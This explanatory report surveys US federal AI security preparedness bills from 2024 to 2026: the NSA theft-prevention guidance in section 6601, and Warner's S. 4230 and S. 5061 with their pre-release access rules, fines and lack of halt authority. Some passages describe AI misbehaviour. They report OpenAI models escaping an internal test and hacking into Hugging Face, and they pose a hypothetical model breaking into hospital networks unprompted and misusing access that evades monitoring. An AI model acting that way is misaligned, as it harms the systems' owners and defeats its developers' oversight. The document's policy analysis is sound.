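# Federal AI Security Preparedness and Incident-Response Bills Without Shutdown Powers, 2024–2026

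## What a preparedness bill does and what shutdown authority would add

Between 2024 and 2026, members of the United States Congress introduced several bills to prepare the federal government for threats from artificial intelligence. Some would require an agency to write a playbook of procedures and recommended defenses before an incident happens. Others would create a channel for reporting failures, start a testing program or require a yearly threat assessment. None would grant halt authority, the power to order a developer to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system already built or in use. A preparedness bill directs agencies to plan, assess, test or collect reports without granting that authority.

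These bills address different dangers. Foreign governments may steal model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Terrorists may use AI tools to plan attacks. Developers may also lose control of an AI system, meaning that it acts outside their intent and they cannot promptly stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped onto the open internet during an internal test and hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In a survey of pending AI legislation that summer, the law firm Buchanan described many members of Congress as hurrying to pass guardrails.

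Most of the bills that would bind companies apply only to frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which each bill defines differently. S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, covers any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Senator Mark Warner's 2026 bill, S. 5061, covers a model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, according to the text published by Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). A computing threshold is simple to check from a developer's records, but it misses smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. A definition based on ability can include those models, but only if someone has tested them first.

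### Four steps of federal power

The federal government can have four levels of power over an AI developer, from weakest to strongest: giving advice, requiring the developer to report or submit to testing, setting conditions on release, and ordering a halt. Preparedness bills mostly stop at advice or at reporting and testing requirements, though a few go as far as setting conditions on release.

Advice means that an agency studies a danger and publishes recommendations for developers, who break no law by ignoring them. For example, the U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), H.R. 3919, would have the National Security Agency write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft and report on it to Congress within 270 days. It places no duty on any company. Voluntary reporting also falls into this category. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative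 Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of pending bills, describes H.R. 9333 as a voluntary program, with a national database, for reporting AI flaws, which are weaknesses that could cause harm, whether or not they have.

The government can make security advice binding on its suppliers without a new regulatory law by writing it into contracts. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires security standards for the AI that the Pentagon adopts, and the legal publication Lawfare notes that these standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. Companies that do not sell to the Pentagon would not have to follow them.

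Reporting and testing duties bind the developer itself. Under H.R. 9477, the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers the law covers and what they must report. A covered developer would have seven days to file a report after it knew or believed that reportable activity had occurred. What counts as an AI incident, an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, therefore depends on the bill and sometimes on rules that an agency has yet to write. Testing duties require more disclosure. S. 2938 would require developers to hand over code, training data, model weights and architecture details on request. These duties give the government information, but the developer still decides whether the model keeps running.

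A release condition bars a developer from putting a model on the market until it has done something specified. S. 5061 is the clearest example among the preparedness bills. A provider would have to enter its frontier model in a public registry and give the NSA access at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts this with the voluntary framework set up by Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026. S. 2938 also contains a release condition, since a developer could not lawfully deploy its system without joining the testing program.

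S. 5061 requires access, though, not approval. Steptoe's summary of the bill lists enforcement by the Attorney General but no power for the NSA to reject a model. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a provider that skipped the process would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. At that minimum, a year of penalties would cost $36.5 million, which a large developer could pay. The minimum in S. 2938 is $1 million a day.

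Halt authority differs from these measures in who decides whether to withdraw a model, and when. Suppose a model passes its tests, goes on sale in March, and in July begins breaking into hospital networks without any user asking it to. If the government has only issued guidance, the developer may or may not have followed it. Under a reporting duty like the one in H.R. 9477, the developer would have to tell the Commerce Department about the break-ins within a week of learning of them, if the department's rules cover such an event. Under S. 5061, the NSA would have had three weeks with the model before March and might have noticed the tendency. In all three cases, the developer alone decides in July whether to pull the model. Halt authority would let an official make that decision. Two House bills of July 2026 would grant this authority, the AI Kill Switch Act to the Secretary of Homeland Security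 and the FRONTIER Act to the Secretary of Commerce.

Most developers would presumably withdraw such a model without an order. Shutdown authority matters when a company disputes the danger or stands to lose too much by stopping, and even then an order works only if the company can still switch the system off. Unlike advice, a mistaken order takes a useful product away from everyone who relies on it. Buchanan reports that Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, has worried that too much federal intervention could threaten innovation, and that he prefers targeted action on matters such as catastrophic risk. Bills that place their duties on agencies avoid most of that dispute.

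### The agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, so it knows much about how foreign spies steal data. Its AI Security Center is responsible for protecting AI systems from foreign threats. According to Lawfare, Congress wrote the center into law through the defense act for fiscal year 2025. Sen. Mark Warner had proposed a similar center in May 2024 in his bill S. 4230. It was to include a research test-bed for companies and academics, according to a summary from Warner's office (2024).

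The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes technical standards, most of which companies adopt by choice. It also keeps the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models by agreement with their developers. The Commerce Department set up CAISI without a statute establishing it. H.R. 9363 would require NIST to house a similar center with a slightly different name.

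The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, pipelines and hospitals defend their networks. It also supports the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, which gives each publicly known software weakness an identifying number. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill on AI security would bolster voluntary cyber reporting processes* (2024) reports that S. 4230 would have required NIST to update its vulnerability database, and CISA to update the numbering program or create a new process, to cover weaknesses in AI.

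The Energy Department is a less obvious choice, but it runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, so it has scientists with security clearances and places to do secret work. S. 2938 relies on these resources for a testing program that the department would have to start within 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would be standardized, and in some cases classified, and would assess how likely a system is to escape control, assist a foreign adversary or threaten critical infrastructure.

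### How a bill becomes law, and why most do not

A member of Congress introduces a bill, numbered "S." in the Senate or "H.R." in the House, and the chamber refers it to a committee. Warner's first bill, *S. 4230* (U.S. Congress, 2024), went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and H.R. 3919 went to the House intelligence committee. The committee's chair largely controls whether a bill gets a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Both chambers must then pass the same text. In the Senate, this usually requires 60 of the 100 members to agree to end debate first. The bill becomes law if the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber override his veto.

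A recent energy-permitting bill shows how much support that takes. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 just to advance it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1 and sent it to the president, as reported in The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026).

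Few bills get that far, and the AI bills of 2026 mostly stalled in committee. On July 29 Cruz postponed a markup of AI legislation until September because senators could not agree on a package. In the House, Energy and Commerce chairman Brett Guthrie would not commit to any comprehensive AI bill, telling reporters, "I'm not sure if we'll get there before the election." WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported in September that the House had one week to act before recessing until after the November midterms.

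Bills that have not become law when a two-year Congress ends lapse, as S. 4230 did in January 2025. The sponsor must then reintroduce the bill under a new number and start over with a new set of committees. The 119th Congress ends in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. New committee chairs may well favor stricter bills, but Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself, can veto them. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, from early December 2026, found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

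Small provisions can pass more easily as part of the yearly National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and permits spending but does not itself provide the money. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA* (2025) notes that Congress has passed one every year since 1961. Because members expect it to pass, they try to attach their own proposals, and a modest proposal can become law without its own floor vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) found "numerous" cyber provisions in that year's act, with a subtitle on AI. A proposal that many members or companies oppose is harder to attach because it can reduce support for the whole act.

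The act for fiscal year 2027 may not follow the usual course. The House passed it 216 to 212 in July, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still called the bill's future uncertain, with the level of defense spending as the main dispute.

### The bills and their status

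As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the eight preparedness bills in the table below as a standalone law. One, on terrorist use of AI, had passed the House. Part of the NSA playbook proposal became law as section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 defense act; AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) contains the text. Sponsors and status for the 119th Congress come from Steptoe's list, which runs to August 3, 2026; autumn reporting includes no enactment since. The two House bills with halt authority are listed at the end for comparison.

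| Bill | Sponsors | Agency | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act of 2024 (S. 4230) | Warner (D-VA), Tillis (R-NC) | NIST, CISA, NSA | Public database of voluntary incident reports; AI Security Center at the NSA | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919 / S. 3202) | LaHood (R-IL); Young (R-IN), Kelly (D-AZ) | NSA | Playbook or guidance on securing advanced AI | Introduced; part enacted as section 6601 |
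| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 1736 / S. 4762) | Pfluger (R-TX); Scott (R-FL) | Homeland Security | Yearly assessment of terrorist use of generative AI | Passed House November 19, 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R-MO), Blumenthal (D-CT) | Energy | Developers must take part in federal testing | Introduced |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | Ross (D-NC), Hurd (R-CO), Beyer (D-VA) | NIST | Voluntary flaw reports and a national database | Introduced |
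| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Obernolte (R-CA), Foushee (D-NC), Babin (R-TX) | NIST | Center to assess AI risks and exchange information | Introduced |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Moran (R-TX) | Commerce | Developers must report within seven days | Introduced |
| Secure AI Development Act of 2026 (S. 5061) | Warner (D-VA) | NIST, NSA, CISA | NSA access 21 days before release; public registry | Introduced |
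| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D-CA), Moran (R-TX) | Homeland Security | Ability to shut systems down; halt authority | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R-CA), Trahan (D-MA) | Commerce | Audits and incident reports; halt authority | Introduced |

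## The NSA playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft

The NSA playbook went from a House bill to law in about six months, and Congress removed much of it on the way. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced H.R. 3919 on June 11, 2025, with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced their own version, S. 3202, on November 19. On December 18, President Trump signed the defense act for fiscal year 2026. Section 6601 gave the NSA a standing duty to write guidance on preventing AI theft.

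Concern about the security of AI models predates the bills. The NSA announced its AI Security Center in 2023, after one of its studies identified theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to Schneier on Security's *NSA AI Security Center*.

The sponsors raised the same concern. Young argued that American leadership in technology depends on protecting that technology from adversaries racing to steal the best systems. Kelly said that AI now supports so much of the country's defense, infrastructure and economy that a weakness in AI exposes all of them, as FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* reported. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* put Chinese developers seven to ten months behind. It focused mainly on the theft of unreleased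 models that American companies use internally.

### The House bill

H.R. 3919 would have protected "covered AI technologies." The congressional text defines these as advanced AI systems with capabilities so critical that the NSA director determines their theft would pose a grave threat to national security. Its examples include systems that match or exceed human experts in chemical, biological and nuclear matters, cyber offense, persuasion, model autonomy and self-improvement. The bill set no computing threshold, so the director would have decided which systems qualified. The definition did not depend on whether a system had been released, so it could include the internal models described as a concern in The Cipher Brief.

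The definition of theft was also broad, including any unauthorized copying of models, weights, architectures or core algorithmic insights, whether by hacking, through an insider or by "exploitation of public interfaces." That phrase would probably cover distillation, in which someone sends a model a large number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. The thieves could be foreign governments or any other actor with enough resources.

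The playbook was to have five elements:

1. Weak points in advanced AI data centers and among leading developers, especially those that ordinary computer security does not address.
2. The components and information that would most help a thief build comparable systems.
3. Strategies to detect, prevent and respond to cyber threats.
4. The levels of security, if any, that would require substantial government involvement.
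5. An analysis of how the government would be involved, including a hypothetical secure government project to build such systems.

The second element covered know-how as well as files. According to RAND, a nonprofit research organization, know-how is harder to guard. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its insights about training exist in code, documents and employees' memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. RAND estimated that more efficient algorithms increase effective computing power roughly threefold each year, and warned that stolen insights could save an adversary years of work.

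The NSA could put detailed methods and intelligence assessments in a classified annex, but it also had to write an unclassified part with general guidelines for companies. This division made sense because describing how a particular foreign service breaks into data centers could reveal how the NSA found out, while many of the engineers who need the warning have no security clearance.

To write the playbook, the NSA would have had to review developers' safety and security policies, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit AI facilities. It would also have had to work with a federally funded research center that had studied how to protect AI models from foreign governments. RAND is an obvious candidate, since it published a separate report on protecting model weights from a range of attackers.

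The bill would have required the director to give the House and Senate intelligence committees a progress report within 90 days of enactment and a final report within 270 days, with a public version of the final report. Five months after the bill was referred to the House Intelligence Committee, Congress.wiki (2025) listed no further action.

### Government involvement and the rule of construction

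The fourth and fifth elements went beyond security advice. The fourth concerned government involvement in the "development or oversight" of highly advanced AI. Development means the government helps build the system, while oversight means an agency supervises the security of a system built by a private company. The words "if any" allowed the NSA to conclude that no level of security required either role.

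For example, a company can probably keep out ordinary criminals with its own staff and a good security budget. To stop a foreign intelligence service from recruiting one of its engineers, it may need government background checks and secret intelligence about the recruiters. The NSA would have had to decide at what point private effort stops being enough and explain in the fifth element what the government should do about it.

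The hypothetical project in the fifth element would have built covered AI in a "highly secure governmental environment." The NSA would have had to consider at least how such a project would protect weights, vet and clear its staff, control access, counter foreign spies and respond to emergencies. In effect, the agency would have written an outline for a government AI laboratory. The bill provided no money to build one and no authority to take over a private company, but the outline would have made a government laboratory easier to propose if Congress later decided that private ones could not keep spies out.

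The drafters added a rule of construction, a clause limiting how courts and agencies could interpret the law. Under it, nothing in the fourth element would "authorize or require any regulatory or enforcement action" by the government. Even if the NSA had found that the most capable models needed military-grade protection, no agency could have cited that finding as legal authority to require that protection from a developer.

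The clause was narrow and would not have stopped an agency from acting on the NSA's findings under another law. It also might not have stopped the Pentagon from writing the playbook's recommendations into its contracts, since a purchasing condition is arguably neither regulation nor enforcement. It did not mention the fifth element, probably because that element called only for an analysis. The clause may not have been strictly necessary, because an order to identify something does not give an agency the power to enforce it, but it made the bill's limits explicit to companies that might have worried about the word "oversight."

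### From playbook to guidance

S. 3202 left out both elements on government involvement. It also left out the rule of construction, since there was nothing left for it to limit. The text in AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) calls the product "security guidance" and does not use the word "playbook."

The fifth element of H.R. 3919 listed staff vetting, access controls, counterintelligence and protection of model weights as features of the hypothetical government project. S. 3202 instead made them part of the guidance for protecting AI systems generally, and omitted the project's security clearances and emergency response plans.

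The senators also expanded the guidance to cover sabotage as well as theft, and the AI supply chain, meaning the models, data, software and computing environments that go into an AI system. Under their version, the NSA would prepare classified material for briefing service providers and consult other agencies as appropriate, including CAISI and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Their version also lengthened the reporting deadlines to 180 and 365 days.

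The idea became law through the yearly intelligence authorization act, which sets policy for the spy agencies. On November 28, 2025, the House Intelligence Committee reported the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), whose section 411 was titled "AI security playbook." The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would instead have had the AI Security Center set up a research test-bed to work on security with frontier AI companies and researchers. The two committees then negotiated a single text, which Congress included in the defense act.

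| | H.R. 3919 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | AI Security Playbook | Security guidance | Security guidance |
| AI covered | Advanced AI whose theft would be a grave threat, as the director determines | Same | Advanced AI, with no definition |
| Adversaries | Nation-states and other highly resourced actors | Same, if foreign | Nation-states only |
| Danger | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
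| Specific defenses | Listed for the hypothetical project | Weight protection, staff vetting, access control, counterintelligence | None |
| Government involvement | Levels that need it; hypothetical project | None | None |
| Work with developers | NSA must consult them | NSA must consult them | NSA may collaborate, on a voluntary basis |
| Public version | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | 90 and 270 days | 180 and 365 days | None |
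| Rule of construction | Yes, for the fourth element | None | None |

The enacted text, available from the Senate Intelligence Committee, keeps the first three tasks of the original playbook. The NSA must identify the vulnerabilities specific to advanced AI, the elements that would help an adversary who gained access to them, and strategies for defense and recovery. Congress kept the language on sabotage and supply chains from S. 3202. It also allowed the NSA to provide computing resources to its partners, a provision that may be left over from the Senate's test-bed.

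A criminal group that stole weights to sell them would fall outside the guidance unless it worked for a foreign state. Section 6601 does not define "technology theft," so the NSA must decide whether distillation counts. According to Bluhm (2026), in *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, settled part of that question for national security agencies by directing them to secure advanced AI against malicious distillation. The sentence in Section 6601 that creates the NSA's duty mentions only theft, although sabotage appears later, in the list of what the agency must identify.

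Congress kept most of the instructions about what the guidance should contain but dropped most of the provisions that would have let outsiders check whether the NSA had written it.

### No deadline and no public sign of the guidance

Section 6601 provides that the director "shall publish" the guidance and may update it "from time to time," but it sets no due date. If Congress had kept the schedule in H.R. 3919, the progress report would have been due on March 18, 2026, and the final report on September 14. Under the schedule in S. 3202, the dates would have been June 16 and December 18.

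The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* does not mention section 6601, so it does not supply the missing deadline. It sets deadlines of 30 to 270 days for several other agency tasks and discusses section 6602, on the agencies' own use of AI, in detail. A deadline could still exist outside the statute, because the statement incorporates directions from both intelligence committees' reports and refers to a classified annex.

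As of early December 2026, the NSA does not appear to have published its section 6601 guidance. Its earlier AI publications dealt with other subjects. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* described April 2024 advice on deploying AI systems and the center's plans for further work on topics including model security. In May 2025 the center issued recommendations on protecting the data used to train and run AI (NSA, 2025). In early December 2025, two weeks before section 6601 became law, the NSA and other agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

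The closest match came in March 2026, when the NSA published guidance on AI supply chains. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* lists the risks it covers, including data poisoning (planting bad examples in training data) and techniques for extracting private data from a model. The guidance overlaps with section 6601, which also covers the supply chain. But it seems mainly concerned with the weaknesses an organization takes on with outside data, models or software, which is a different problem from stopping a foreign service from copying a developer's weights. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the document is not meant to stand alone and refers readers to general advice on supply-chain security.

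The NSA may be fulfilling its duty even though it has released no public document. Section 6601 allows the director to publish the guidance at a classified level and choose which agencies, researchers and companies receive it, so a few developers could already have a classified version. The intelligence committees can ask the NSA whether it has finished, but the public has no report to consult.

### The intelligence bill for 2027

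Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, reported S. 4615 on May 20, 2026. The committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has eleven sections on AI, two of which would give the AI Security Center more work with private companies.

Section 701 would start a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence about foreign attempts to break into AI systems, sabotage them or extract a model's abilities to copy it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the recipients as frontier AI developers. The bill instead covers Americans who develop, deploy or operate AI models or essential infrastructure, but only if they do so for the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. A frontier developer without such work would receive nothing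 through the program, although its weights might be just as valuable to spies.

The section also forbids the NSA to use the program to set "standards, requirements, or best practices" for AI development. The program is therefore weaker than a playbook in one respect, since the NSA could use it to tell companies about a threat but not to recommend a general defense. Participation would not count as regulatory approval.

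Section 704 would revive the research test-bed from the Senate's previous bill. Private and academic researchers could use it at a subsidized price and test companies' models before release if the companies consented. The NSA would then share voluntary guidance based on that testing. Unlike section 6601, this guidance would also address foreign actors who use an American model for hacking, weapons design or surveillance without stealing it.

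Section 704 has a drafting problem. It amends the AI Security Center's governing statute, apparently as it stood before section 6601 changed it. It would insert a new paragraph (3) and a new subsection (d), where section 6601 has already placed the theft guidance. The guidance duty would remain under new numbering, but its cross-reference to subsection (d) would then point to the rules for the test-bed. Congress can easily fix this before passage. The section would also direct the NSA to use resources provided under a 2023 executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025, which suggests the drafters reused older language.

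Most of the other AI sections concern the government's own conduct. They would require reviews of how intelligence agencies use AI in lethal targeting, labels on AI outputs used for that purpose, reports to Congress on novel uses, and research on whether AI could cause accidental escalation with foreign countries. Section 710 would require the NSA to review whether the government's process for handling security vulnerabilities works for AI. Section 709 would affect companies indirectly by requiring the Director of National Intelligence to give the president and the intelligence committees a risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of certain AI technology, including American model weights.

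Section 711 would require agencies to remove models that have generated child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images, unless the agency or the provider fixed the problem. It is not a shutdown power, because it applies only to intelligence networks and the provider could keep selling the model to everyone else.

S. 4615 is on the Senate's calendar, and the House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July, as ExecutiveGov reported. Congress passed the last two intelligence acts as part of the defense act, and the prospects for the 2027 defense act were still uncertain in November.

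### Objections to the NSA's role

The proposal attracted little public criticism, perhaps because it places no requirements on companies. People who distrust the NSA because it is a surveillance agency might object to its staff visiting AI companies, some of which hold the private conversations of millions of users. FedScoop noted that the American Civil Liberties Union sued the NSA in 2024 for records on how it uses AI and what that means for civil liberties. H.R. 3919 would also have exempted the NSA's consultations from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings.

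Neither H.R. 3919 nor section 6601 gives the NSA any new power to collect data, and companies can refuse to collaborate under section 6601. Section 701 of S. 4615 states that it authorizes no new collection of intelligence on Americans, and it requires consultation with a civil liberties officer. But the same section would exempt whatever companies share with the government from public disclosure. Secrecy is reasonable for security weaknesses, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to verify that the civil liberties protections are being followed.

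Another objection is that voluntary guidance is too weak. The RAND report on model weights warned that if AI improves quickly, adequate security will require major investments that start immediately. Guidance does not fund them, and a developer in a close race has a reason to postpone the expense. Supporters can answer that developers already want to protect their most valuable property and that the NSA knows things about foreign hackers that no company can discover alone. This is a good argument for sharing intelligence, but a company acting in its own interest may still spend too little on security, because the rest of the country bears most of the national security damage from a stolen model.

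### What guidance against theft does not cover

Section 6601 addresses foreign states that want to steal or damage an AI system. Many other dangers fall outside that scope. For example, a terrorist can use a chatbot through an ordinary account without stealing anything, and weights that a developer has published can no longer be protected from copying. Once a foreign government has a copy of the weights, the NSA can help the victim repair its network, but no guidance will get the copy back.

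The biggest omission is the risk of a model acting on its own. H.R. 3919 did mention autonomy and self-improvement, but only as abilities that would make a stolen system dangerous. Nobody had stolen the OpenAI models that escaped an internal test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. A developer could follow good advice on stopping foreign spies and still lose control of its own system.

Some defenses would help with both problems. Network controls that stop a spy from sending weights out of a data center may also stop a model from reaching the internet. But vetting employees does not help when a model misuses access its developer gave it, and software that looks for foreign hackers may treat the model's activity as normal.

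The NSA could address loss of control under its current definition of security and the statute. Its page for the center, now named NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing." Section 6601 also permits voluntary collaboration on model "safety and security." Neither the page nor the statute requires the agency to write about loss of control.

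S. 4615 comes closer, though only for the government's own information and systems. Section 703 would have the intelligence agencies track security compromises of their AI systems. It would also have the Director of National Intelligence consider rules for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out actions themselves. The rules could require logs of what an agent does, monitoring for unexpected behavior and ways to reverse unauthorized actions. They would apply only to agents that work with intelligence information, so they would not cover an agent running on a commercial developer's own servers with no connection to that information.

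## Senator Warner's AI security bills of 2024 and 2026

Section 6601 lets the NSA work with a commercial developer only if the developer agrees. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a similar arrangement for testing models in 2024. His bill, S. 4230, would have let researchers study a company's model at the NSA with the company's consent. His 2026 bill, S. 5061, would instead require the company to hand over the model at least 21 days before releasing it.

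### The 2024 bill

Warner introduced S. 4230 on May 1, 2024, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican and his co-chair of the Senate Cybersecurity Caucus. The bill treated AI largely as a new kind of software with new kinds of weaknesses. Their one-page summary, *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (Warner and Tillis, 2024), argued that tracking weaknesses and near-misses helps organizations fix the worst problems first, and cited aviation as an industry where incident reporting had improved safety.

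An ordinary entry in a vulnerability database names a program, the affected versions and usually the update that fixes the fault, but AI flaws often do not fit that form. If someone has planted bad examples in a model's training data, there may be no faulty code to repair, and the developer may have to retrain the model. The Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have given NIST and CISA 180 days to start adapting their two vulnerability-tracking systems to AI flaws that an outsider could exploit. The agencies would have had to develop a separate procedure for any type of flaw that did not fit.

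NIST, working with CISA, would also have had a year to set up a public database of AI incidents. The bill divided these into safety incidents, which raise the risk of harm to people, property or the environment, and security incidents, which make it easier for an outsider to manipulate a system or extract information about it. For example, it is a safety incident if a hospital's scanning software starts to miss tumors, and a security incident if a stranger learns how to make the software misread scans.

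Reporting would have been voluntary and open to companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics. NIST would have decided which reports were serious enough to include, giving priority to critical infrastructure, potential catastrophes and widely used systems. It could also have added incidents from public reports, so a company could not always have kept an incident out by not reporting it.

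The NSA would have had 90 days to establish the AI Security Center. The center would have written guidance on attacks against AI systems and run the test-bed for outside researchers. Companies could have kept their proprietary models out of the test-bed, but the bill allowed the NSA to offer "potential contractual incentives" to those that agreed to include them.

House members introduced a bill with the same name, H.R. 9737, in September 2024. That year's defense act established the AI Security Center but left out the test-bed.

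### What the 2026 bill would require

Warner introduced S. 5061 alone on July 21, 2026, as part of a larger package of AI bills. The table compares it with the 2024 bill.

| | S. 4230 (2024) | S. 5061 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models for testing | With the company's consent | Mandatory, at least 21 days before release |
| Duty to act on test results | None | None |
| Registry of frontier models | None | Mandatory before release |
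| Incident reports | Voluntary | Voluntary, with more confidentiality |
| Help against foreign threats | Recommended practices for the AI supply chain | Recommended practices and a pilot program for sharing intelligence |
| Penalty on companies | None | At least $100,000 a day for withholding access |

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would have an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board develop tests to determine whether a model counts as a frontier model. The Secretary of Commerce would set up the Board at NIST within 90 days. NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each have at least one seat. The secretary would add outside experts, including some who work for AI developers, and sponsor the members for top-secret clearances.

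Members could not vote on matters that would directly benefit them or their employers. The rule is sensible, but it might exclude industry experts from decisions about which models the law covers, where their knowledge would be most useful. The Board would also advise developers on issues such as how to protect models from dishonest employees and how much to spend on safety research. It could not approve or reject particular models.

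The Board would have 120 days to meet and adopt bylaws, but no deadline for finishing its tests. The 21-day access rule has no delayed start date, so it would presumably apply once the bill became law. Until the Board finished its tests, each company would have to judge for itself whether its model "could be modified to exhibit" high performance at a dangerous task, which is difficult because a model that seems harmless may become dangerous after further training. King & Spalding advised developers near the threshold to document how they decide whether the rule applies to them.

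NIST would have 90 days to establish the public registry. A company could contest having to register a model, but the bill includes no similar way to contest having to give the NSA access.

### A model's 21 days at the NSA

Suppose S. 5061 is law, the Board has finished its tests, and a developer plans to release a model on June 22. The tests show that the model is very good at breaking into computer networks, so it counts as a frontier model.

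By June 1, the developer must give the AI Security Center access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it. The developer must also enter the model in the registry, but can wait until just before the release.

During the next three weeks, the NSA could examine the model and let others try it in a secure test-bed. The bill specifically includes companies that operate critical infrastructure or maintain its computer systems. If a water utility discovered on June 15 that the model could take control of its pumps, it would have a week to start repairing its software before the public got the model. This early access may be the most useful part of the bill, because the utility could protect itself even if the developer changed nothing.

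The NSA director would then share guidance with the developer, which might recommend blocking certain requests or waiting a month so that other utilities can make repairs. On June 22, the developer could release the model unchanged without a fine, because it gave the NSA access on time. It could also release the model if the NSA had not finished testing.

If the developer instead released the model without giving the NSA access, NIST would notify the Attorney General, who would have to warn the developer before taking action. A warning on June 29 would give the developer until July 6 to withdraw the model and provide access. If it complied, it would apparently pay nothing for the two weeks the model had been on sale. If it refused, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day since June 22, which would come to at least $3 million after 30 days.

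The fine would accrue for as long as the model was available without the NSA's guidance. A developer that missed the July 6 deadline and later gave the NSA access, but kept selling the model, would continue to be fined until the NSA issued its guidance. The bill sets no deadline for that guidance.

### Whether an official could stop a release

S. 5061 would not let any official delay or refuse a release because of a bad test result. The NSA's guidance is meant to "inform voluntary vendor actions," and the Attorney General could fine a company only for withholding access. King & Spalding likewise described the bill as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime." The firm also noted that the bill has no process for resolving disagreements over test results and does not explain how companies would take part in a classified review.

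The fine applies only to someone who has violated the access rule, so a company that gave access on time would owe nothing even if it never received the guidance. The penalty clause does refer to a model on sale "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance," which, read alone, suggests that a company needs the guidance before it can sell.

The bill also requires the Attorney General to "enforce this section," but it does not mention court orders. An Attorney General might argue that this includes asking a judge to take a model off the market if it was unregistered or the NSA never received it. Even if a judge agreed, the order would be based on the company's failure to register or provide access, so it could not apply to a company that had done both.

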